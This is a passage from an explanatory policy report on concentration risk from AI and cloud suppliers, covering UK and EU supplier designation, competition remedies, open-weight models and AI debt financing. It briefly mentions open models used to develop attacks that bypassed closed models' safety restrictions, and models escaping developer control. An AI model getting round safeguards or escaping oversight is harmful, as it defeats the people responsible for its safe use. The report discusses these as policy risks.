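| November 2026 | Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payments software |
| November 2026 | Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Processing of trades and investor communications |
| November 2026 | Form3 UK Limited | Connections between banks and payment systems |

The first four designations took effect on 13 July. The Treasury announced the other five on 17 November and expects the total to remain small.

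Form3 is far smaller than Amazon, so its place on the list suggests that the test can identify suppliers that are more important than their size implies. Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that Form3's chief legal officer linked the regime to recent technology outages.

The list covers some of the AI supply chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, and Google and Microsoft also develop models. The Treasury did not specify in its July announcement whether the services under oversight include those models. Even if they don't, a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud benefits when regulators make Amazon's data centres more reliable. A bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic may not benefit, because Anthropic also rents computing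 elsewhere. The Memphis data centre that probably contributed to Claude's outage in September belongs to SpaceXAI, which is not on the list.

### Whether to designate an AI developer

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, which recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of that year. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, wrote in *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks* that a widespread outage could trigger a systemic failure as AI providers become more embedded in finance. She pointed to the Amazon outage of October 2025, which also affected the tax authority.

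By April the Treasury had still designated nobody. Hillier was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. The minister responsible replied that officials were gathering evidence and that she expected the first decisions that year. When the Treasury named the four cloud companies in July, the committee welcomed the news but added that the government might need to designate AI firms as the use of AI expanded, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Treasury has yet to act on the part of the recommendation that covers AI firms.

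The Bank of England answered that it already has the legal means. In her April letter to the committee, Breeden wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but she expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly".

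Waiting was reasonable given the evidence in April. The October survey gives it some support, since the three largest suppliers had a smaller share of models than of cloud computing, and models are easier to replace. But waiting is safe only if regulators can see the danger coming. They can demand information only from suppliers that the Treasury has designated, so before designation they depend on surveys of banks and what developers volunteer. A useful first step would be to require large AI developers to report which critical services rely on them, without applying the rest of the regime. This would place little burden on developers and would help the Treasury decide when to go further.

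In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* examined the government's powers over AI developers in general. It identified gaps including no statutory right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. Designation would partly fill each gap, but only for services to the financial sector, so a hospital using the same model would not have the same protection.

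### The European Union's version

The EU regulates financial firms' technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Three EU agencies, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. They published their first list on 18 November 2025, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. The list has 19 suppliers, according to the National Law Review. It includes Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg but, as in Britain, no specialist AI developer.

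| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three EU financial agencies |
| Factors in the test | Materiality of the services; number and type of firms using them | Effect of a large failure; importance of the firms affected; their reliance on the supplier for critical functions; substitutability |
| Orders to the supplier | Binding directions | Recommendations, which the supplier must follow or explain why not |
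| Orders to its clients | Regulators can ban or restrict use if this won't threaten stability | National regulators can make firms suspend or end use, as a last resort |
| Fines | None | Up to 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months |

The EU can fine a supplier for withholding information, obstructing inspections or failing to report on what it has done, but not simply for rejecting a recommendation. The fines can reach 1 percent of turnover for up to six months, so a supplier that refused to cooperate for the full period would pay at most about 0.5 percent of a year's turnover. That would hurt a cloud company but hardly threaten its survival.

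British regulators can order a supplier to fix a problem but can't fine it for refusing. EU regulators can't directly order a repair, though they can fine a supplier for hiding a problem. The EU's test is better for AI because it considers how easily a supplier can be replaced. The EU also has better information, because DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and report them, and the agencies use these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee.

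### What the United States does instead

The United States has no public list of technology suppliers that are critical to finance. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal bank regulators can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. This lets regulators examine some suppliers without first designating them as critical, but the authority depends on individual banks' contracts and isn't designed to measure how much a whole sector relies on one company.

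A separate body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, can designate financial companies whose distress could threaten US financial stability. It can also designate payment and clearing systems, but its powers would not cover an ordinary AI developer. Its record suggests that designations can be hard to sustain. It designated four nonbank companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

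### The FSB's twelve practices

Countries without a designation regime can still press financial firms to manage their dependence on providers. In June 2026, an FSB consultation report proposed twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. They cover strategy, governance, risk management, adapting the organisation, rating the materiality of each use, choosing models, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber resilience and third-party risk.

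The twelfth practice is the most relevant to dependence. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon) summarises it as more thorough checks on suppliers, stronger contracts, continued monitoring and exit planning. Firms should also consider concentration, the supply chain and how they would continue if the supplier failed. The practice on materiality supports this one by letting a firm limit expensive exit plans to the uses that matter most.

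Banks told the FSB that they often couldn't find out how an outside AI supplier had trained its model or what it did with the bank's data, yet they remained legally accountable for the results. In another of the FSB's case studies, a large bank built a machine-learning model for trading, found that it did not consistently beat the existing software, and postponed it. The bank could still use the existing software because it had tested the new model before discarding the old one.

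The practices are not binding, but Freas and colleagues expect them to influence supervisors because the practices bring together what leading regulators already ask for. The consultation closed on 22 July, and the FSB was to consider the replies before settling the final text. The main limitation, which stronger wording would not remove, is that the practices are addressed to individual firms, so a hundred banks could follow them carefully and still all rely on the same developer and the same backup.

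### Health, energy, telecommunications and government

Outside finance, most rules for critical sectors concern cybersecurity. The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, transport, health, water, telecommunications, public administration and other sectors, along with cloud companies and data centres. Organisations must manage security risks, including those from direct suppliers, and plan how to keep operating during disruptions. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For the most important organisations, countries must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

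NIS2 mostly covers organisations based on their sector and size. It also covers smaller organisations in those sectors if they are a country's only provider of an essential service, which is a simple test of whether a provider can be replaced. AI development is not a listed sector, though a developer may be covered if its service counts as cloud computing. Under NIS2, a hospital must consider the security of its AI supplier, but no regulator has the job of counting how many hospitals use the same one.

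Britain's equivalent rules date from 2018 and cover fewer sectors. In June 2024, a criminal cyberattack on Synnovis, which analyses blood tests for several London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. The rules covered the hospitals but largely excluded Synnovis. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed letting regulators designate suppliers as critical if an incident could disrupt essential services and significantly affect the economy or daily life. This would bring something like the financial regime to health and energy, with more emphasis on security.

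American rules vary by sector. Electricity companies must follow standards on supply-chain security. Health-care organisations need contingency plans for systems that hold patients' electronic records, and so do contractors that handle those records. Telephone companies report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission, and the FedRAMP programme assesses the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. An AI provider might be subject to several of these rules without any regulator considering how many organisations would stop operating if it failed.

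Dividing supervision by sector can also hide a shared dependence. Suppose a developer supports 8 percent of the critical tasks in each of ten sectors. Each regulator sees larger suppliers in its own sector and does not supervise this one. If the developer fails, those tasks stop in all ten sectors at once, and a hospital that has lost its own system may find that its power company and its bank are in trouble too. Only an authority that can see across sectors would have listed the developer for supervision.

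### Why the AI Act measures capability

The EU's AI Act, which applies across all sectors, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The category mainly concerns a model's capabilities, not how much others depend on it. A model belongs in it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

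A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters times the number of text fragments it learned from. The estimate does not depend on how many hospitals use the model. A model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

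The threshold makes sense for the dangers lawmakers had in mind, such as a model that helps people build weapons or escapes its developer's control. Such a model can be dangerous on the day of its release, before anyone depends on it. Developers also know before training begins roughly how much computing they will use, whereas the number of organisations that depend on the model only becomes clear later.

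*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* rightly objects that such a test can miss small but essential systems, although the European Commission can also place a model in the category after considering several other criteria. One of these is reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But this threshold doesn't measure how much those users depend on the model. A model used only by thirty hospitals to assign emergency beds would fall below it, while one used by 10,000 shops to write advertisements would meet it.

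Developers of models in the category must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act does not require the developer to give hospitals notice or help them move to another model. It therefore does little to limit the disruption from withdrawing a dangerous model. Rules based on dependence, such as DORA, could do that, and they matter most for models in this category that critical sectors also depend on.

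### A council for systemically important technology

*Systemically Important Technology*, a Texas Law Review article, proposes applying bank regulators' criteria to technology firms and creating a Technology Stability Oversight Council, modelled on the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Federal technology regulators would sit on the new council, which would designate "systemically important network institutions" for closer scrutiny.

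The article distinguishes this from competition law, which concerns a company's power over its market. A company can have many rivals and still be dangerous to lose if its customers can't switch to them in time. The proposed council would also identify important companies before examining their conduct, because behaviour that is harmless at most companies may be reckless at one that everyone relies on.

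Its main evidence that such companies exist outside finance is a study by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. They used companies' disclosures about major customers to map who supplied whom, then estimated the losses across the economy if each company's revenue fell by 1 percent. Amazon's drop caused the largest estimated losses, $77 billion, but the largest relative to revenue came from GoDaddy, which registers internet addresses and which few people would have listed among the most important American companies.

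This method would need changes before anyone used it on AI. The disclosures cover only customers that provide more than 10 percent of a company's revenue. An AI developer with 10,000 customers of similar size would have none to disclose, so the map would miss most of the organisations that depend on the developer. The method would also need to account for outages, which matter more for deployed AI than falls in revenue. Amazon's suppliers suffer when it earns less, but an outage at its data centres harms its cloud customers.

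The article also describes how a service can become hard to do without while its owner remains financially weak. Ride-hailing companies draw passengers away from public transport, which may then cut its routes. If investors stop funding the ride-hailing companies' losses, a city could lose both services. The article raises this as a possibility to investigate and does not claim it has happened. Several AI companies also rely on investors to cover heavy losses, and their customers may be giving up the alternatives.

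Such a council would solve the problem of the developer with 8 percent of every sector. It would also need staff, data and a legal power to demand information, and it might well face the same lawsuits as the financial council. As a smaller reform, existing regulators could share their lists of critical suppliers and add up the results. This would identify most of the same companies if every regulator had a list, but few currently do.

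### Whether designation could make the problem worse

Investors may take designation as a sign that the government considers a company indispensable and would therefore rescue it. In the lending example at the start, a company with a 5 percent chance of failing paid about 9.5 percent interest. If designation led lenders to expect the government to repay them in one failure out of five, the rate would fall to about 8.3 percent. The company would save about $114 million a year on $10 billion of debt, a discount that rivals without a designation would not get.

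But the rate would fall by the same amount if lenders expected no rescue but supervision had reduced the chance of failure from 5 percent to 4 percent. Cheaper borrowing after a designation is therefore weak evidence of a guarantee. A better sign would be that lenders stopped reacting when the company took on more risk.

American experience suggests that designation isn't always an advantage. MetLife went to court to overturn its designation, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold much of its business and had its designation removed in 2016. Both companies probably thought the burden of extra regulation outweighed the value of an implied guarantee. The British regime is less demanding, and all four cloud companies publicly welcomed it, though companies tend not to criticize a new regulator in public. DORA allows a supplier to apply for designation, which suggests that EU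 lawmakers thought some might want it.

The British rules partly address this by forbidding a designated supplier to imply that regulators endorse it. The government also does not promise it money. Investors may still expect a rescue, because they care about how badly the government would need the service if the supplier failed. The government can more convincingly rule out a rescue if there is a workable plan to keep the service running without saving the company. A small borrowing advantage from an expected rescue hardly matters to Amazon or Microsoft, which have ample money of their own, but it could matter a great deal to an AI developer that depends on outside funding.

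Designation might also protect large suppliers from competition. If compliance cost each supplier £5 million a year, a cloud company that earns £2 billion a year from British finance would spend 0.25 percent of that revenue on it, and a payments company that earns £25 million would spend 20 percent. Rivals that the Treasury has not designated pay nothing, so at first the burden falls on companies that are already important. But banks might come to treat the list as a mark of quality and avoid suppliers that are not on it. Regulators can check for this when the more detailed supplier reports arrive in 2027, by comparing how many new contracts designated suppliers won before and after July 2026.

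A designated supplier can still use its importance against the regulator. *Systemically Important Technology* notes that large platforms have at times suggested they might leave countries whose rules they found too onerous. The threat may be a bluff, but a regulator whose banks cannot manage without the supplier has to take it seriously. The regulator's bargaining power depends less on its legal powers than on how quickly the banks could switch suppliers. It may therefore be most useful to require a designated AI developer to help clients prepare to leave, such as by providing data in a usable format, giving long notice before retiring models and regularly rehearsing the switch with them.

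## Reducing concentration through competition, portability and open models

Governments can also try to reduce the number of organisations that depend on the same supplier. They can make suppliers easier to leave, stop one company from controlling several layers of the AI supply chain, pay for alternatives, or keep AI out of certain work. Britain and the European Union have concentrated on cloud computing. By late 2026 they had made it cheaper for customers to leave a cloud provider, but had little evidence that more were doing so. Open-weight models do more to reduce deployers' dependence on a single AI developer, but nobody can recall these models once they are released.

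### The right to leave a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch provider since 12 September 2025. Providers can require no more than two months' notice, and the old provider then normally has 30 days to help move the data and applications. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. Providers may charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all.

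Ending charges for moving data out will hardly affect a small deployer. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example has 2,000 gigabytes of letters and logs, and its provider charges five cents a gigabyte to move them. The office would save $100 on a switch that costs it $250,000. A hospital group with five million gigabytes of scans would save $250,000, which might well affect whether it switches.

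The Data Act makes leaving a provider free, but providers may still charge customers, at cost, for transferring data between two clouds they use at once. If the hospital group copied 100,000 gigabytes a month to a backup cloud at the same five cents per gigabyte, it would pay $60,000 a year. In an outage, a live backup is more useful than the right to leave, because a hospital can't wait three months to switch providers.

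The Data Act probably covers AI models that companies offer over the internet. But customers have no right to take a provider's trade secrets with them, so the benefits office would probably still lose its fine-tuned model.

### Britain's cloud inquiry

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating cloud computing in October 2023, after a referral from the communications regulator, Ofcom. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition "is not working well". Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of British spending on cloud services. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use* (2026) reports that switching was extremely rare and that few small or medium-sized customers used more than one cloud. TechRadar's opinion piece *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in*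 puts the share of customers who switch at less than 1 percent a year.

The CMA's inquiry found barriers to switching that have nothing to do with quality, although satisfaction may also help explain the low rate of switching, since many customers told the CMA that they valued the services. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that OVHcloud, a French competitor, called technical differences between clouds "the most important obstacle". Staff trained on one cloud also have to learn another. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud, Azure, so running that software elsewhere cost more.

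The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud computing, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for now and to rely on voluntary steps. Both companies agreed to drop data-transfer fees for customers who switch providers, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA acknowledged in *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

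The CMA said that by October 2026 the companies had removed the switching fees and begun to connect their data centres, starting with Google's. The CMA's announcement did not include the number of customers who had switched or added a second cloud. The next update is due in spring 2027.

The CMA has also agreed with both companies to work on how login and access controls operate across clouds. This could make a second cloud much easier to use, but if a hospital logs in to both clouds through one company's service, a failure of that service locks the hospital out of both.

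The companies took voluntary steps within eight months of the inquiry's final report, but these steps covered only what they were willing to offer. The CMA found no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, so it opened a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026 and in October proposed giving the company strategic market status in that area. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

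That case could matter more for AI than the cloud inquiry. More than a million British organisations use Microsoft's business software, which increasingly includes its AI assistant, Copilot. If competing assistants can't work properly with Word and Outlook, an organisation's earlier choice of office software in effect determines its AI provider.

### The EU's investigations of Amazon and Microsoft

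The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that many businesses must go through to reach customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to treat Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services. Its preliminary view in June 2026 was that it should, although neither service met the law's usual size thresholds. The Commission considered the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud, according to *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* (The Brussels Times). It also found that the two companies seemed to capture much of the new demand from AI, according to *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules* (Pala, 2026).

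At the end of November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission would confirm both cloud units' gatekeeper designations within weeks and add new conditions. The companies would then have six months to comply, so customers would see little change before mid-2027. Existing gatekeeper duties include letting customers move their data, making services work with competitors' products, and limiting how much the company favours its own products.

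Amazon has about 30 percent of the European cloud market and Microsoft 25 percent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Microsoft objects that regulators are overlooking Google's growing power. It has an interest in saying so, but if most customers who left Amazon and Microsoft went to Google, the market would still depend on the same three companies.

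### Separating cloud and model businesses

A government could forbid one company from owning both a cloud and a leading AI developer. Vipra and Korinek regard break-ups as a last resort if other measures fail to keep the market open to newcomers. Their examples include barring investors in leading model developers from investing in computing or in products such as search. They also suggest regulators could stop cloud companies from investing in model developers.

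No government has yet separated cloud and model businesses. In June 2024 the UK's CMA was "not currently minded to prioritise" separation even in its cloud inquiry, according to ISPreview's *Competition Watchdog Goes Soft on Structural Remedies for UK Cloud Market* (2024). The best-known precedent is the breakup of AT&T, which gave up its local American telephone companies in 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue then fell from about 90 percent to roughly half by the mid-1990s. But the local companies later merged with one another, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005.

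Separating a cloud company from its AI model business would remove its reason to favour that model, but the model would still run in the same data centres, so a fire there would disrupt the same hospitals. Splitting the cloud company into two competing clouds could reduce that risk if they stopped sharing buildings, software and login systems, which could take years.

Separation might also leave fewer AI developers, since many start-ups depend on investment from large technology companies. Reviewing mergers and partnerships before they take effect is less disruptive. Vipra and Korinek note that acting afterwards is often too late, because the buyer may already have the other company's technology.

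### Common interfaces

If two providers accept requests in the same format, a deployer can switch between them with much less programming. Many AI companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, because so many programs use it. Amazon and Microsoft have also adopted standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds. The CMA expects that this may eventually make switching easier.

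Vipra and Korinek suggest Open Banking as a model for regulation. Britain required its nine largest banks to let customers share account data with other companies through a common interface. Millions of people now use services built on it, though the large banks have kept most current accounts. AI might well follow the same pattern, with many new products but only modest switching between the main providers.

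Deployers would still have to test a replacement. A common interface can also introduce a shared weakness if everyone implements it with the same software. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what programs do, exposed systems at thousands of otherwise unconnected organisations. Regulators should therefore standardise the format of requests and let companies write their own software for it. Vipra and Korinek add that no potential market leader should control the shared infrastructure.

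### Public computing

A government can buy its own AI chips and decide who may use them. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Switzerland's federal technology institutes trained an alternative model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer and published its files in September 2025.

These machines give researchers access to computing they could not otherwise afford, but they are too small to replace a commercial provider. Isambard-AI has about 2.5 percent as many chips as Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre described earlier. It was also built for research, and when research projects are using all of its capacity, it has none left for hospitals in an emergency.

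A government could cheaply make its public research computers available as a backup for hospitals by reserving the right to pause research during a serious outage. It would have to install the hospitals' fallback models in advance, approve the handling of patients' data, and rehearse the switch. A few thousand chips might then support one sector's most urgent work. The chips would still come from Nvidia, so public computing does little about a chip shortage.

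### Buying from two suppliers

Public bodies can require a second supplier when they buy. NASA did this in 2014, when it paid both Boeing and SpaceX to develop crewed spacecraft. Boeing's capsule had thruster faults and helium leaks on its first crewed flight, in 2024, so NASA sent it back empty. The two astronauts came home in SpaceX's capsule the following March. The second contract cost NASA billions of dollars, but without it the agency would have had to take a greater risk on Boeing's capsule or ask Russia for seats.

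In 2022, the Pentagon replaced a cancelled single-supplier cloud contract with one shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But each office can still place its whole order with one of the four. A rule meant to prevent outages therefore has to require a tested backup for each critical task, not just several approved suppliers.

How a sector divides its work between suppliers also matters. Suppose 100 hospitals each have two suppliers, but all use A for daily work and B as the backup. If A fails, all 100 stop at once and B needs spare capacity for all of them. If half use A first and half use B first, the failure of either supplier stops 50 hospitals, and the other needs spare capacity for only those 50. Hospitals buying separately would probably not arrive at this division, so a health ministry would have to arrange it.

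The main obstacle is the first-year cost. The TechRadar opinion piece argues that each public body's renewal with Microsoft looks like good value, but that together the renewals narrow every later choice. A ministry that wants two suppliers should pay for the second from a central budget, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of the sector.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

A deployer can run an open-weight model without relying on its developer. If the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or has a dispute with the government, the deployer's copy keeps working. The deployer can keep the same version for years, fine-tune it and own the result. It can also rent the model from several hosting companies and move between them without changing its prompts.

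The deployer also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as fixing security problems and watching for misuse. It still depends on the developer for better versions, which the developer doesn't have to publish. Licences differ, and some restrict commercial use, so a hospital should check that it may keep using its current model if the developer changes the terms for later releases.

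The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models is small for most deployers. A bank that changes its model once a year is, on average, using one that is at least six months old. The lag matters more in work where opponents use the latest models, such as defending computer networks. The four-month figure is an average across general tests, so the lag could be much longer for a particular job. It could also grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their models.

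Running these models still takes scarce hardware. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. One copy therefore needs at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, and serving many users at once takes more. Many deployers would rent those chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size that Verint chose for its customer-service chats, fits on a single chip. Open models therefore make a deployer most independent when the task is simple enough for a small model.

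The same freedom makes a dangerous open model very hard to withdraw. Its developer can publish a warning but has no list of who holds copies and no way to disable them.

If an open model has an accidental fault, such as giving wrong drug doses, most deployers will want to stop using it once they hear about the fault. They are hard to reach, but a public register of critical deployments would help. A warning is nearly useless if the danger is that criminals can use the model, because they will keep their copies. Open models can also weaken other companies' safeguards. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used Meta's Llama to develop attacks that bypassed the safety restrictions of leading closed models.

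The earlier rule for withdrawing a model applies when withdrawal removes all of the danger. If withdrawal removes only a fraction *r*, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*rH*). For example, if three-quarters of the danger remains because attackers keep their copies, *r* is 0.25, and the 2.5 percent threshold in the earlier example with fallbacks rises to 10 percent. As *r* approaches zero, withdrawal is no longer worthwhile, and stopping the model is useful only before its release.

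The lag between closed and open models helps a little. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January, an open model might have it by about May, which gives governments and developers about four months to prepare. The concentration of computing in large clouds also helps, because a government can order those clouds to stop hosting a model, though it can't reach private copies. Such an order would interrupt most uses of a very large model but hardly any uses of a small one.

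For these reasons, open models are a good fallback for ordinary work, such as sorting a hospital's letters, which doesn't require dangerous capabilities like finding new software vulnerabilities. The case for open models weakens as their capabilities become more dangerous.

### When extra suppliers don't help

Adding a supplier reduces only the risks that it doesn't share with existing suppliers. If all model developers run on the same cloud, an outage of that cloud would stop all of them, whether there are five or ten.

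| Addition | What it protects against | What can still affect both |
|---|---|---|
| A second developer on the same cloud | One developer's bankruptcy or faulty update | An outage of that cloud |
| A second cloud with the same login service | A fire in one cloud's data centre | A login failure |
| A second company hosting the same open model | One host's outage or price rise | A flaw in the model |
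| A new cloud with the same make of chip | One cloud company's failure | A chip defect or shortage |
| A reseller of the main model | A dispute over the original contract | Almost any technical fault |

Before a government funds a new supplier, it should identify which layer of the supply chain, such as models or cloud computing, the money would make less concentrated. Subsidizing a new model developer that rents its computing from Amazon may be good industrial policy, but it would not have given users a working alternative during Amazon's outage in October 2025.

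### Whether more providers make AI safer

People who worry about outages tend to want more providers, while people who worry about catastrophes caused by very capable models often want fewer. An outage at one of four equal providers stops a quarter of the sector, but with twelve it stops only a twelfth. However, if a single careless company can cause a catastrophe, extra companies add to the danger. If each frontier developer independently has a 1 percent chance a year of releasing a disastrous model, the chance that at least one does so is about 3.9 percent a year with four developers and about 11.4 percent with twelve.

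That calculation assumes that companies are equally careful regardless of how many there are. If competition makes them less careful, twelve companies would be even worse. Vipra and Korinek add that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. But a dominant company can use its profits to buy more chips and hire more researchers, and so reach dangerous capabilities faster. It can also lobby governments more effectively against safety rules.

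Vipra and Korinek want regulators both to keep the market open to newcomers and to hold leading developers to standards like those for public utilities, including on reliability and safety. One of their proposals, modeled on bank capital rules, would require developers to invest in safety research in proportion to the risks.

Governments can avoid much of the conflict between competition and safety by making existing providers easier to replace instead of creating new ones at the frontier. Switching rights, common interfaces and tested backups reduce dependence on any one provider without adding developers of the most capable models. Competition among models behind the frontier also gives hospitals and banks alternatives at less risk. Some conflict remains, because customers who can leave easily may abandon a provider that delays a release to make it safer. Applying the same safety rules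 to all frontier developers would reduce that disadvantage. Subsidies for new frontier developers have the weakest case on these grounds, because they add a competitor to the race and may leave the cloud and chip markets as concentrated as before.

### Keeping AI out of some critical functions

Vipra and Korinek also ask whether some critical systems are "better kept off-limit" for foundation models. Such a limit prevents dependence, so it works even if every model shares the same flaw. They don't say which systems they have in mind.

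Nuclear power offers a precedent for limiting dependence on ordinary software. Since 1993, American regulators have expected designers of digital safety systems to check whether one software fault could disable several safety functions and, if so, to provide a different kind of backup. This lets plants use digital controls without relying on them alone. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further for one function, agreeing that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

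A government could limit how much of a function relies on any one AI model, rather than ban AI from that function. A complete ban would give up AI's benefits, which in ambulance dispatch could include lives saved by faster answers. If a country has 30 ambulance control rooms and no more than ten may use the same model, a faulty update to one model affects at most ten, and the others can take some of their calls. This works only if the other models don't share the fault, so some control rooms should use simpler software or experienced dispatchers instead.

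A ban makes most sense where serious harm begins within minutes and no fallback can take over in that time. It is also far easier to impose before anyone has adopted the technology. Once control rooms have let their dispatchers go, a government has to recruit and train replacements before it can remove the AI. Inspectors would also have to check whether software updates had added AI to the dispatch system.

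## Letting an AI company fail without losing the service

Supervision can make an AI provider less likely to fail, and competition can reduce the number of organisations that depend on it, but an important provider may still run out of money. The government could then rescue the company, let the service stop, or let the owners and lenders take their losses while someone else runs the service until customers have moved. The third option requires money, machines, staff and legal rights arranged in advance. It could plausibly work if one company fails alone, but it is less likely to work if several fail together, which is a real possibility given how the industry now borrows.

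### Debt and circular deals

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their AI investment out of profits, but they now also borrow heavily. The largest cloud and data-centre companies sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Their share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, has risen from less than 1 percent in 2024 to 10 percent, according to an IMF figure reported in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The spending forecasts of nine large companies total $4.1 trillion for 2026 to 2030, according to the OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026).

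Roughly $65 billion of the hyperscalers' borrowing doesn't appear on their own balance sheets, according to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine. The best-known case is Hyperion, Meta's data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta rents the campus from a $27 billion joint venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm. Much of the money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Meta can leave when its first lease ends after four years, though it has promised investors limited compensation if the campus is then worth too little.

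Suppliers also finance their customers. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that agrees to buy $30 billion of its chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's October 2026 review of 14 such "circular" deals made since 2023. Investors put in roughly $300 billion of equity, and the deals also involved $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if the companies that made those promises spent all $950 billion on keeping them, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors.

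If the developer in the chipmaker example fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its expected sales. Lenders who financed data centres for those chips may lose money too. In *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, Stan (2026) reports that Wu warned of a "triple whammy" from circular deals. Outsiders can't easily estimate the damage because the companies often disclose little about the terms. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS also sees a risk of borrowers pledging the same asset more than once. If two lenders each believe they can seize the same $1 billion of chips, at least one of them has much less protection than it thinks.

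Chips can also lose their value before the debt that paid for them is due. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026) warns that frequent upgrades could squeeze profits and require more borrowing, and the BIS found that most hyperscaler bonds last more than five years. The risk is smaller for Microsoft's lenders, who can rely on the whole company's income, than for a fund whose only borrower is a data centre with one tenant.

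### How losses could reach banks, pension funds and insurers

A bank that has never lent to an AI company can still lose money when one fails, if it has lent to a private credit fund that financed the company's data centre. Vamvakidis and Wu report that links between weaker banks and such funds are deepening. In the IMF's adverse scenario, banks as a whole would remain resilient, but those holding 22 percent of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

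Pension funds and insurers buy hyperscalers' bonds and shares, and some also hold private credit, which is hard to sell quickly. They increasingly use the same asset managers and rely on derivatives, contracts that can require them to pay cash when prices move against them. In a crash, many could need cash in the same week. Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets* quotes the IMF economists' concern that these investors would sell the same assets and push prices down further. The losses may fall on retirees, including people who have never used a chatbot.

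Private credit funds can also run short of cash, because some have promised to lend on demand. Suppose a fund has promised borrowers up to $2 billion and keeps $500 million in cash. If data-centre developers turned away by other lenders ask for $800 million, the fund has to sell loans or borrow to raise the other $300 million, even if none of its borrowers has defaulted.

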